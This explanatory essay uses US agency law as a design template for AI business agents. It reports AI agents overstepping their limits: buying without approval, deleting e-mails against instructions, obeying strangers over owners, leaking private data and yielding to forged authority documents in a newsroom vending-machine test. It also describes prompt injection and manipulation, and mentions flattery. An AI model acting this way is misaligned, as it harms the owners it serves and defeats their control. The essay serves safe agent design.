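# Agency law's duties of loyalty and limits on authority as a template for AI business agents

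## How agency works between people, and what an AI business agent is

Agency law governs cases where one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in dealings with outsiders. When a shop manager orders stock, a broker sells shares or a lawyer settles a claim, the resulting rights and debts belong to the principal. Most of the rules are common law, which judges developed case by case. The rules determine what the agent has authority to do, whose interests the agent must serve and when an outsider can hold the principal to a deal the agent made.

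Companies now sell software that does some of the same work. A language model with access to a payment account can order goods, answer customers and negotiate prices while the owner is away. Legal scholars have argued about the legal status of such programs since the early 1990s. More recently, lawyers and computer scientists have begun to draw design requirements from agency law.

In the United States, the usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private association of judges, lawyers and academics. It is a summary of the law, not a statute, but it carries unusual weight. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, Deborah DeMott credits the three successive Restatements (1933, 1958 and 2006) with making agency law more alike across the states. Seven states have their own agency codes, but she notes that outcomes there often match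 the common law. DeMott is not a neutral judge of the third Restatement's standing, since she was its Reporter, or chief drafter, but the absence of a comprehensive American treatise on the subject since 1914 gives her view some support.

### What makes someone an agent

Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that one party must act for the other's benefit rather than their own. It arises when one person (the principal) lets another (the agent) know that the agent is to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees.

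An agency relationship requires both sides to assent, and the principal must express that assent in words or conduct. As DeMott explains, people can usually create an agency without a written document or even a contract, but an agent needs written authority to sign a kind of deal that the law requires to be in writing. If an agreement provides for one party to take legally binding steps for the other and under the other's control, the two are principal and agent, and the fiduciary duties apply, even if a clause in the agreement denies it.

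Acting on the principal's behalf means representing the principal. DeMott describes the agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality, not a substitute for it. When the shop's manager signs a supply contract, for example, the owner owes the money. Economists use "agency" far more loosely, for almost any arrangement in which one person's conduct affects another's interests, so they call company directors the agents of the shareholders. The Restatement's introduction says that this relationship is not true agency. Much confusion in writing about "AI agents" starts from mixing up the legal and economic meanings in the same way.

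The principal must also have the right to control the agent, though it need not exercise that right from hour to hour. The right includes giving new instructions after the work has started and ending the agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), California's officials had declined to defend a voter-approved amendment to the state constitution, so the campaigners who had proposed it defended it in federal court. The United States Supreme Court held that the campaigners were not agents of the state or its citizens, because they owed California no fiduciary duties and neither the state nor its citizens could tell them how to run the case.

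A principal has the right to control an agent, but the Restatement's commentary accepts that this control will be incomplete in practice because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Any agent useful enough to delegate to will have to interpret its instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the commentary's line in explaining why principals are vulnerable.

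### Three parties, one of them absent

The definition mentions two people, but principals usually appoint agents to deal with someone else, such as a customer, supplier or landlord. Lawyers call this outsider the third party, and in business the usual word is counterparty. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) divides the legal consequences of agency into inward-looking ones, which concern what the agent and principal owe each other, and outward-looking ones, which concern what happens when the agent deals with a third party.

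Delegation is possible partly because the law protects counterparties, the outsiders who deal with agents, as well as principals. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe what would happen if the rules protected only principals. Agents would sign contracts, and principals would keep the profitable ones and disown the rest. Counterparties would soon learn that they could not rely on an agent's signature and would stop dealing with agents. Principals could then no longer get work done through other people.

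The principal's absence makes things hard for both the counterparty and the principal, who cannot watch the agent work. Kolt describes the principal's problem as what economists call information asymmetry, which begins before the agent starts work and continues afterwards. An employer knows less about a job candidate's failings than the candidate does, and may later struggle to tell whether the work was done well, because direct supervision is expensive and performance figures can be misleading. For software agents, Kolt gives the example of an online business whose owner can easily see whether it made a profit, but will find it much harder to see whether the profit came from practices she would have forbidden.

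Desai and Riedl expect software to allow better monitoring than one person can manage over another. They are probably right that the records are better, since a system can log every message and payment, which no human manager does. But an owner who reads a month of logs line by line has more or less gone back to running the business, so the logs help only if someone or something picks out the entries that matter.

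The counterparty has a different gap in its knowledge. A supplier who takes an order from a shop manager did not hear the owner tell the manager what to buy. DeMott and Tan point out that even when the agent did have permission, the third party often has no access to the facts that would prove it. Likewise, Stern and Greenwood observe in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that outsiders who deal with an AI purchasing assistant may not know what its user told it and have to rely on what they can see.

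Much of agency law is a response to these two kinds of ignorance. The rules that bear most on a business with an absent owner are these:

- Actual authority is what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done, going by the principal's own words and conduct.
- Apparent authority is a power to bind the principal that rests on an outsider's reasonable belief, provided the belief traces back to something the principal said or did.
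- The duty of loyalty obliges the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency.
- The duty of care obliges the agent to work with the competence and diligence normal among agents in similar circumstances.
- The duty to report obliges the agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want to have or that matter to the job.

### What an AI business agent is made of

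An AI business agent is a language model with tools, memory and standing instructions that buys, sells or negotiates for a business. On its own, the model can only take in and produce text. Engineers call the additions scaffolding, and Kolt groups them into planning, memory and tool use. Planning needs the least scaffolding. The model breaks a large task into smaller ones, in some systems because it is instructed to reason step by step. Several parties supply the other parts.

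| Part | What it is | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained program that turns incoming text into outgoing text, including requests to use a tool | The developer, meaning the company that trains it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins | The platform (the company that builds the model into a product) and the owner of the business, who may each write part |
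| Tools | Connections to other software, such as payments, e-mail, a stock list or web search | The platform sets them up; banks and suppliers often run the other end |
| Memory | Notes and records in storage outside the model, for later retrieval | The platform provides the storage; daily operation fills it |
| Context window | All the text that the model can take into account at one moment | The developer limits its size; everyone in the conversation adds to its contents |

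Suppose a customer writes to ask for a lower price. The product's software fills some or all of the model's context window with the system prompt, any relevant notes from memory, the conversation so far and the new message. The model then produces either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, for example to look up the stock level. If it requests a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again. A day's trading consists of many such rounds.

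The owner's instructions and the customer's request both reach the model as text in the same context window. A human manager who hears a customer ask for half price easily remembers that the owner is the boss. In an AI business agent, that distinction has to come from training and product design.

The owner also has less influence over the agent's behavior than an employer might expect. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a shorter forerunner of their 2026 article, notes that the system's objective may come from its developer, its user or both. The developer first trains the model to predict text, then adjusts it with examples of preferred answers and ratings of its output. In this second stage, most developers aim for what the field calls helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An owner who signs up for the finished product gets the tendencies this training produced and whatever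 the platform has added. Human employees also bring existing habits, but they do not usually come with standing instructions from two other companies, as an agent can from its developer and platform.

### Legal status and design template

People bring two separate but easily confused questions about such systems to agency law. One is whether the software is legally an agent. United States law does not currently treat it as one. The Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and DeMott has likened them to typewriters and fax machines. However, Stern and Greenwood think that a firm operating a purchasing assistant for its customers might itself count as the customers' agent.

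The other question is what a designer can learn from the rules, whatever the software's legal status. Desai and Riedl propose to read agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". They do not want courts to apply the law to software directly. One reason is that agency, as section 1.01 defines it, requires consent by both sides, and a program cannot consent. Another is that the law controls human agents largely through the fear of paying damages or losing money they have earned, which does not deter software. Kolt similarly uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and leaves its direct legal application to others.

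An example from Riedl and Desai shows how agency law can be adapted to AI agents. An assistant has to send a document overnight and may spend up to $100, but he spends $150. If the extra spending falls outside his authority, he has to bear the $50 himself, and that prospect should make him careful. The prospect of paying doesn't deter an AI agent, but the principal is still harmed when she pays for something she did not allow. A designer can try to prevent that harm with a different remedy, such as payment software that rejects any charge above $100. This works well for numerical limits but helps much less with rules that depend on what an agent could reasonably believe, as many agency rules do.

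Scholars disagree about how far this approach can go. Desai and Riedl are optimistic because, in their comparison of the two fields, a human agent has "great room to disobey" a duty to inform the principal, while a software agent has little. Kolt is more doubtful. He argues that the usual ways of managing agents (incentives, monitoring and penalties) may all fail with systems that work very fast and make decisions nobody can readily interpret. He also cites experiments in which AI systems withheld information or flattered their users. The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Payments pass through a tool, and software around it can report every one, but the reasons for a payment lie inside the model, where a duty to inform is much harder to build in.

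Desai and Riedl also fault Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and overlooking the outsiders who make contracts with them. Kolt's proposals do consider the interests of society at large, but that does little to help a supplier who wants to know whether an order is binding. A template drawn from agency law has to account for these outsiders too.

### A shop for a month

An example makes the rules easier to compare. The owner of a small shop goes away for a month and leaves an AI business agent in charge. She tells it to run the shop at a profit, give no discount above 10% and spend at most $500 on any one order. The shop's standard item costs the shop $20 and sells for $30.

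In 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its office. Desai and Riedl write that the model turned down good offers and sold goods at a loss.

In the example, the shop earns $10 over the item's cost on each sale at full price. A 10% discount lowers the price to $27 and the margin to $7. The shop would cover the item's cost at any price down to $20, a discount of one third, so a sale at $25 would make money but break the owner's instructions. A $500 order buys 25 items, which sell for $750 at full price, a gain of $250 before rent and other costs. At the lowest permitted price, they sell for $675, a gain of $175.

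The owner corresponds to the principal, and the customers and the wholesaler are the counterparties. Customers can see the $30 price and whatever the system writes to them, but not the 10% limit. The wholesaler sees an order in the shop's name but doesn't know about the $500 ceiling. The owner can see her bank balance, but only if she remembers to check it. Her instructions take up three lines in the system prompt and leave many questions open, such as whether free delivery counts as a discount, or whether two $400 orders to the same wholesaler on the same afternoon count as one.

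## Actual authority, or what the owner has allowed

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes its principal wants done. This rule can be hard to apply because principals can rarely give complete instructions. Sitkoff (2013) considers it all but impossible to foresee every situation an agent will meet, and almost never feasible to write an instruction for each situation the principal does foresee. He also thinks that curbing the agent's discretion is a poor remedy. An owner uses an agent partly so that someone can exercise judgment in her absence. Most of the law on actual authority is therefore about how to read instructions that leave things out.

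### The test, step by step

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority to act if it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to do so. That belief must rest on the principal's "manifestations" and be reasonable when the agent takes a step with legal consequences for the principal.

Manifestations are the principal's words and conduct toward the agent. A wish that a shop owner keeps to herself doesn't change her manager's authority. Her conduct can give him authority without words. If she has paid for his Friday flower order for a year without complaint, he may assume that she wants it to continue. A wholesaler's assurance that "your boss always takes the large crate" can't create actual authority by itself, because it doesn't come from the owner.

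The agent must also actually believe that the principal has allowed the act. Desai and Riedl quote the Restatement's commentary, under which authority is absent if the agent did not believe this or could not reasonably have believed it. A manager who suspects that the owner would object, but goes ahead because a strained reading of her words would allow it, acts without authority.

Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), sets out what makes an agent's reading of an instruction reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning comes first. For example, if an owner has told her manager that she counts free delivery as a discount, he must count it as one too, even if other shops don't. If the agent doesn't know the principal's meaning, he must read the instruction as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, the facts he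 has notice of and his fiduciary duty to the principal. That duty rules out a reading that suits the agent at the principal's expense.

An agent's actual authority can depend on when the agent acts. According to the commentary, even an agent with clear, detailed instructions has to decide what to do when the time comes to act. Suppose the wholesaler raises the price of the shop's standard item from $20 to $28 in the second week. A 10% discount still brings the selling price down to $27, but each discounted sale now loses $1. A manager who knows about the increase can hardly believe that an owner who asked for a profit still wants those discounts.

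Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* teaches students to check whether the agent's belief is reasonable and whether it rests on the principal's manifestations. A designer can use both checks without settling whether a language model believes anything, which philosophers dispute. A tester can take any discount or order, look for the owner's words that support it, and judge whether a sensible person with the same information would have read them that way. The rule about private doubts has no reliable counterpart in software. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, but Desai and Riedl warn that this text may not match how the model arrived at its output.

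### Express and implied authority

Actual authority covers both what the principal directed in words (express authority) and whatever is necessary or incidental to it (implied authority). In Open Casebook's example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, although nobody mentioned gasoline. Courts can read implied authority broadly. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), which Desai and Riedl cite, a federal court in Texas held that an agent's authority to recruit workers for a chicken plant in a remote place included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

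Standard terms of sale are a harder case, and an AI business agent that orders online will accept them constantly. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, in which roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles that came with an agreement displayed on the package. The court cited section 2.02's commentary on incidental acts and held that the agreement bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, also from 2018, the court found that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form. Accepting a seller's terms is part of buying shingles, but planning a client's taxes doesn't include giving up the client's right to take a hospital to court.

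Desai and Riedl illustrate implied authority with an example. At 3 p.m., a boss tells her assistant that a document must reach an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning and that it is urgent, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. FedEx would cost $150, UPS $100 and the US Postal Service $75. The assistant chooses FedEx. Desai and Riedl conclude that he probably had authority to spend the $150, because the boss set no price, stressed the urgency and could expect him to think of FedEx. The test is what he could reasonably believe that afternoon, even though she might have preferred the $75 service on reflection. Under the Restatement's commentary, less specific instructions give the agent wider implied authority. The agent's reasonable acts bind the principal, even though she may later regret granting such wide discretion.

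In Riedl and Desai's version, the boss sets a limit of $100, the deadline is 10 a.m., and UPS costs $95 while the Postal Service costs $75. They think choosing UPS would still be reasonable, given recent problems with the mail.

In their 2026 article, Desai and Riedl also imagine a message in which an AI agent reports the $150 choice to its user, giving the price and promising arrival "before 10:00 a.m." They use the message to discuss the user's surprise at the cost, but her deadline was 9:00. If FedEx promised delivery only by 10:00, the case for the most expensive service is much weaker, since speed was the reason for paying more.

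### Objectives with pieces missing

Programmers have a version of the same problem. In the textbook model of an AI system, which Desai and Riedl take from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the programmer gives the machine an objective and the machine chooses the actions with the highest expected score. This works for a chess program that can only read the board and move the pieces. With a wider range of actions, the program might win by distracting its opponent or grabbing extra computing power, which the programmer never thought to forbid. Computer scientists call this an incomplete objective. Desai and Riedl also mention an example from a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers, in which a user asks a system to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys a ticket to Japan.

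An employee who did that would have no implied authority for the ticket, because no reasonable person would think the boss wanted it. Riedl and Desai treat implied authority and incomplete objectives as responses to the same problem, which they call under-specification. They are right, but agency law and AI start from different defaults. An objective gives no weight to anything the programmer left out, so the machine may sacrifice those things for a slightly better score. Under section 2.02, an agent has to infer what the instructions leave out from the principal's purposes, the context and the duty of loyalty. The agent can do this only if it already knows how shops, parcels and cakes work.

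Language models have learned much of this everyday knowledge from their training text, and Riedl and Desai expect later stages of training to make them better at inferring the missing parts of a request. They still foresee trouble when circumstances change, such as when an agent shops for groceries just after an outbreak of bird flu. "Get the best price" is a sensible implied instruction for eggs, but it doesn't settle whether the household would rather pay far more than usual or go without.

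### Four decisions in the shop

The shop owner's limit allows a 10% discount, but she did not ask for discounts. The discount cuts the margin on a $30 item from $10 to $7, so the shop has to sell about 43% more items to earn the same amount. A manager has authority to use it to win over a hesitant customer. If he gives it to everyone, including customers ready to pay $30, he will have trouble reconciling that with the instruction to make a profit.

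A 50% discount breaks the owner's express limit, and at $15 the shop loses $5 on each item. Section 8.09 obliges an agent to comply with lawful instructions, so even if the stock were about to spoil and the manager thought the owner would rather have $15 than nothing, he should call her before offering the discount.

The third decision is to order 24 items from a new supplier at the usual cost, for a total of $480. The owner said nothing about suppliers. The manager probably has implied authority if the shop normally sells such goods and he has no reason to think she wants to stay with the old wholesaler. But if the small print on the order form commits the shop to the same delivery every month for a year, the total is $5,760, and a reasonable manager would not read a $500 limit on single orders as permission for that commitment.

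Two orders of $300 are harder to judge from the invoices alone. If the manager wants 30 items today and splits the purchase to keep each invoice below $500, he understands what the limit is for and is working around it. He has no authority to do that, even if the plan fits the owner's words. But if he orders 15 items in the morning, sells out by lunch and orders 15 more, he is responding to new information, and the second order is much easier to defend.

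### What an agent may do and what it is able to do

An agent may be able to do things it has no authority to do. A manager with the company card, for example, can spend $5,000 without authority. The law may then require him to cover the cost, forfeit pay he has earned and, if he was disloyal, pay punitive damages. With a software agent, a designer can remove the ability to overspend beforehand.

A spending cap is a rule in the payment service that rejects any charge above a set amount. A scoped credential is a digital key that gives access to only some functions. It might let the shop's agent read the stock list but not change the list of permitted suppliers. An approval step holds a request until the owner confirms it. All these controls can run outside the model, so a customer cannot remove them by persuading the model.

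Desai and Riedl argue that such controls limit an agent more firmly than the law limits a person. They base this on the application programming interface (API), which specifies how one program must format a request to another and what it will get back. For an agent to buy something, the product must supply the model with a list of tools and the format for requests, the seller's system must accept the order, and the bank's system must approve the payment. In their example, a historian named Marla asks an agent to acquire references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have driven up to $24 million and tries to buy it. The card company's system declines the charge because it exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that it failed.

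The example proves less than it seems to, because a credit limit reflects what the bank thinks Marla can repay, which has little to do with what she wants to spend on a book. If the book had cost $9,000 and her limit had been $10,000, the purchase would have gone through and she would have had to dispute the charge. An interface can enforce the limits on her agent's authority only after someone has turned them into rules that software can check. Desai and Riedl's more careful version includes some such rules. Marla asks for a phonograph under $500, the agent checks with her before it buys one for $399, and she can have her bank alert her to any charge above $250.

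For the shop, a platform might set the payment service to reject single charges above $500 and the checkout to reject prices below $27. These settings match the owner's authority only in part:

| Decision | Does the agent have authority? | Do the settings stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% discount | Yes, where it serves the profit | No |
| 50% discount | No | Yes |
| $480 order from a new supplier | Probably, for ordinary stock on ordinary terms | No, whatever the terms |
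| Two $300 orders, split to avoid the limit | No | No |

A daily limit on the total ordered from each supplier would catch the split order, but it would also block a legitimate reorder after a busy morning. Requiring approval for orders over the limit would therefore work better than refusing them.

Desai and Riedl's argument also assumes that an agent has to go through the intended interfaces. OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own computer, can enter any command there that the user could. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that this gets around limits based on which interfaces an agent knows about, but reply that accounts and payment checks are still obstacles. Those protections help less when the computer belongs to the owner and is already logged in to her accounts. Sellers have met a similar difficulty. Amazon needed a court to keep out Perplexity's shopping agent, which used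 Amazon's site through a browser and concealed that it was doing so. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026.

### Promises in conversation

Some acts need no tool at all. The shop's agent can write "I'll hold ten for you at $20 until Friday" without touching the payment system. The checkout will refuse the price on Friday, but by then the customer has the promise in writing. An Air Canada chatbot did something similar in 2022, when it told a customer that he could have a discount that the airline did not want to give. It had only produced text. (Whether an owner must honor such a promise is mainly a question of apparent authority.)

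Desai and Riedl themselves explain why interfaces are a weak safeguard here. A language model can output anything a person could say in the language, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance. Desai and Riedl rely on training to prevent harmful output. But their examples are bomb threats and defamation, whereas an offer to hold ten items at $20 is polite and helpful, and harms only the owner.

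A designer can regain some control by requiring the agent to get every quotation from a pricing tool, which returns a price within the owner's limits and an expiry date for the offer. A second program can then check outgoing messages for prices the tool did not issue. Guarantees, offers of compensation and remarks such as "we'll sort something out for you" are harder to catch.

### Sub-agents

Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. Kolt asks whether the AI agent may hand some of the work to other agents. Between people, section 3.15 allows an agent to appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The subagent is then an agent of both the appointing agent and the principal, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

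Some AI products divide work this way by design. Microsoft's Magentic-One, which Desai and Riedl mention, has an "Orchestrator" that directs separate agents for browsing the web, handling files, writing code and running commands. An owner who signs up for such a product can reasonably expect that internal division of labor. She might not expect the system to pass her supplier list to an outside service with its own developer and terms, and that step should need her permission. The rule about responsibility does not apply in either case, because one program cannot be held responsible to her for the conduct of another.

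Even within a single product, delegation can loosen the owner's limits. If four sub-agents may each spend $500 on an order, together they can overspend as the manager did with his two orders of $300, but on a larger scale and without any intention to evade the rule. Instructions can also get lost when each sub-agent has its own context window. A sub-agent that negotiates with customers will then receive the 10% limit only if the orchestrating agent or the product's software passes it on.

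### Expiry and revocation

Section 3.06 lists the ways actual authority can end, including the death of either party, the principal's loss of capacity, an agreement between the two, a change of circumstances and a decision by either side to end the arrangement. A revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. The death of an individual principal also ends authority only when the agent has notice, so a manager who has not yet heard of the owner's death still has authority to order stock.

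Notice is an awkward idea to apply to software. An owner's "stop buying" e-mail may wait in an inbox that the product checks once an hour. The model may also receive the message and later lose it when the product trims the conversation to fit the context window. Here the owner has a better remedy than the law gives her against a person, because she can cancel the agent's credentials and stop its purchases whether or not the message has reached the model. She also has to deal with whatever the agent has already started, such as scheduled orders, sub-agents with their own keys and offers that customers haven't yet accepted.

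An agent may also keep trading because nobody has told it to stop. Suppose the owner was due back after a month, but six weeks have passed and the manager has heard nothing. Under section 3.09, his authority ends once the circumstances should lead him to conclude that she no longer wants him to act for her. A human manager would probably start making calls well before then. Software can instead use credentials that expire on the day the owner plans to return and that only she can renew. This is a cruder substitute, but a dependable one, and it also covers her death or incapacity, which the software might never learn about.

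### When to ask first

A human agent who is unsure of his authority has good reason to ask. The principal must reimburse him for what he spends within his authority, but he may have to bear any expense beyond it himself. Software doesn't bear that expense if it guesses wrong, so the designer has to decide when it should stop and ask.

Desai and Riedl distinguish asking for clarification at the start, when the instruction is unclear, from asking for confirmation just before the agent acts. Confirming everything would defeat the purpose of delegation, since an owner with 40 sales a day would face 1,200 questions in a month. They suggest that the agent explain what it is about to do, and why, before any step it cannot reverse. In the courier example, a message such as "I plan to spend $150 because you said this was urgent" would have let the boss set a price limit. The stated reason may be unreliable,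 like any other explanation from a model, but she can check the amount and the delivery time herself.

Section 2.02 suggests a rule for when to ask. The agent should check with the owner when her instruction has two reasonable readings, they lead to different acts, and the wrong act would be hard to undo. It should therefore ask about the new supplier's year-long contract, but not about the choice between two brands of paper bag. The owner may not reply, so the system also needs a default. For the contract, the cautious default is to buy one delivery or none. Caution is harder to define for the courier, because choosing the cheapest service or waiting for an answer could each mean missing the deadline. That default has to follow what the owner cares about most, which she has to specify.

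### How well systems keep to their limits

OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. In February 2025 a *Washington Post* reporter wrote that it had bought him a dozen eggs without asking, for $31.43 including taxes and delivery. Desai and Riedl point out that a notification from his card company gave him a chance to cancel. A model cannot skip an approval step that the payment software enforces, but it can fail to ask if it decides for itself when to do so.

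A year later, OpenClaw ignored a Meta security researcher's instructions about archiving and deleted her e-mails. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a more worrying case from experiments by Natalie Shapira and colleagues (2026). Someone other than the owner asked an agent to do something with the owner's files. The agent recognized that it should consult the owner first but complied anyway, so an instruction to ask when in doubt would not have helped.

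Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents routinely fail both to follow lawful instructions and to refuse unlawful ones. Desai and Riedl are less alarmed by the same experiments. They note that malicious users set off all the harmful behavior, often needed substantial effort to do so, and sometimes failed. This is only slightly reassuring for a shop open to the public, because any customer who wants half price has a month to keep trying. The experiments were case studies, so they show that such failures happen, but an owner cannot use them to estimate how often her own agent would break a limit in ordinary trade.

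A more capable model may not solve the problem. The OpenAI researchers' paper with the cheesecake example, which Desai and Riedl quote on this point, warns that hard-coded restrictions may work less well on more sophisticated systems, especially if developers have not trained a system to follow them. Such a system may find another way to get the forbidden action done in pursuit of its goal. An owner who moves to a newer model should therefore retest the limits she has set.

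### Design requirements

For a product like the shop's agent, the rules on actual authority lead to these requirements:

- The owner can see her instructions in one place, along with her definitions ("free delivery counts as a discount") and the purpose of each limit. The purpose is what identifies a split order as evasion.
- Software outside the model enforces every numerical limit, per order and over a longer period, on the shop's whole account.
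- Credentials cover only the functions that the job needs and expire on a set date. The owner can cancel all of them in one step, including any that sub-agents hold.
- Sub-agents receive the owner's limits word for word and have no permission that the first agent lacks.
- Prices reach customers only through the pricing tool. Guarantees, long contracts and unusual terms go to the owner for approval.
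- The approval step holds the request until the owner answers. She chooses in advance what happens if she does not.
- For each significant order or discount, the system records which instruction it relied on and what information it had at the time. The owner needs that record to judge the decision as it stood then, without the benefit of hindsight.

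## Who can give or widen an agent's authority

A limit on an agent's authority protects the principal only if nobody else can change it. In agency law, actual authority rests on the principal's own words and conduct, so only the principal, or someone she has given that power, can enlarge it. A customer can't add to a shop manager's authority by asking for something, however often, and the manager can't add to it by claiming to have more. If a manager with a $500 limit tells a wholesaler that he may sign for anything up to $5,000, his limit is still $500.

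The manager still has to listen to customers, since most of what a shop does begins with a customer's request. When a hesitant buyer asks for 10% off, the manager uses authority he already has to decide. If a customer points out that the freezer has stopped working, the manager probably has implied authority to call a repairer, because any owner would want that. But if a customer says "the owner told me I could have this for free," that is a claim about authority, and the manager needs to trace it to the owner before acting on it.

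Owners sometimes give instructions through other people. If the shop owner tells her manager to take instructions from her accountant while she is away, the accountant's instructions give the manager authority to act. But that authority must originate with her. A forged letter in her name, however convincing, creates no actual authority because she never wrote it. A careful manager who is fooled by a good forgery may escape blame for the loss, but he still acted without authority.

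### Telling the owner from the customer

A human manager knows his employer's face and voice, and would find it odd if a customer started giving him orders. Cheong and colleagues point out that a human agent is also protected because outsiders can tempt or persuade him but can't directly alter his reasoning.

Third parties come much closer to widening an agent's authority when the agent is a language model, because their messages share a context window with the owner's instructions. So does the text of any web page or email the agent opens. Products usually label each passage by its source, and developers train models to give some sources more weight than others. But the labels are part of the same input, and the training produces only a tendency, which a long or clever enough conversation may overcome.

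Cheong and colleagues add that a model has no secure way to verify who its legitimate user is, and that training rewards it for responding to whatever instructions are in its context. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read. Developers have built defenses against this, but failures persist in deployed systems.

A fairer human comparison might be a manager who has never met the owner and works from a typed log that mixes the owner's instructions with customers' messages. People do badly in such conditions too. Fraudsters get employees to transfer money by emailing them in the chief executive's name, so careful firms require a call to a known phone number before anyone pays.

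### The newsroom vending machine

In 2025, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* put an AI business agent through a test of this kind. Anthropic lent them a vending machine run by its Claude model, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), a radio interview with Joanna Stern, a technology columnist at the paper who took part. Anthropic had already run a similar shop in its own offices. Its *Project Vend* (2025) describes the newsroom as a chance to try the system on adversarial customers in a place the company didn't control. The reporters tested an earlier version with a single agent and a later one with a supervising agent.

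Most of the detail comes from Wilkins's article about the newspaper's experiment, *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, on the technology site Futurism. Anthropic confirms that the reporters found ways to get free goods, but its account has no figures for the newsroom, so the numbers come from press reports.

One agent, "Claudius Sennet", ran the machine. It started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Staff asked for products over Slack, a workplace messaging program, and the agent looked for suppliers, set prices and tracked the stock. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could place orders of up to $80 on its own. A second agent, "Seymour Cash", acted as chief executive.

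At first, the shop agent told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. It became easier to persuade after the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. After about 140 messages, investigative reporter Katherine Long got it to announce an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", during which everything in the machine would be free for two hours on a Monday. Another member of staff then told the agent that charging for goods at any time was against the newspaper's policy, and prices soon dropped to zero. Others persuaded it to sell more than snacks, and it ordered bottles of wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation 5.

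The supervising agent stopped the giveaway. Long came back with forged documents purporting to show that "the board" had suspended the chief executive's powers and, temporarily, all selling for profit. The supervising agent objected for a while and then gave way, and the goods were free again. The team ended the trial after three weeks.

Wilkins reports that the shop was about $1,000 in debt by then. Taken literally, this means it had lost its initial $1,000 and about $1,000 more. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page, which covers Anthropic's partner in the project, also relies on press reports. It is less specific, listing only losses above the initial budget.

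The staff used different means. According to Wilkins, Long first succeeded without falsely claiming any authority, by persuading the agent to use badly the pricing power it already had. The claim about company policy was false but believable, since the machine stood in the newspaper's own office. The forged documents were aimed at the top of the hierarchy. A real board can overrule its chief executive, so the supervising agent would have been right to obey a genuine board order, but it apparently had no reliable way to check whether this one was genuine.

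This is weak evidence of how fast ordinary customers would ruin a shop, because the customers were journalists looking for faults and Anthropic had added no special defenses against manipulation to either version of its own shop. Still, a customer who finds a trick that works can post it online for others to use.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

The newsroom agents at least had a reason to deal with the people who misled them, because those people were their customers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each had a particular owner and asked, among other things, whether the agents would also work for strangers.

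The team set up six agents with OpenClaw. Four used Kimi K2.5, whose developer publishes its weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) with file storage, memory, an e-mail account and access to Discord, a group chat service. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The study defines the owner as the person who sets up an agent and can change or revoke its permissions, and calls everyone else a non-owner. This distinction resembles the legal one between principal and third party. The study also warns that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority", so the name on a chat account doesn't prove that the person using it has authority over the agent.

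The agents did most of what non-owners asked if it didn't look harmful, even when it didn't serve the owner. They ran commands, created and transferred files, and looked things up, all at the owner's expense. One gave a researcher the senders and subjects of 124 e-mails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Cheong and colleagues say the 124 e-mails contained Social Security numbers, bank accounts and medical records, but in the original study those details come from a separate case involving a different agent and planted, fictional data. That agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number but disclosed it by passing on the whole e-mail.

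Another agent treated a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious. It refused, but in doing so it revealed the owner's private e-mail address.

The pattern suggests that the agents screened requests mainly by how harmful they looked. A human agent would first want to know who was asking and whether the owner would want the request met. Screening for harm will catch some of the worst requests, but it protects a shop poorly, because a request for half price looks harmless and still costs the owner $5 an item.

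Asking for confirmation didn't always help. In one case, a researcher who was not the owner wanted an e-mail deleted. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, so it suggested resetting its whole e-mail set-up. Before going ahead, it asked the researcher for confirmation instead of the owner. The owner lost the use of the agent's e-mail and had to reinstall it by hand. An approval step doesn't protect an owner if the request goes to whoever happens to be in the conversation.

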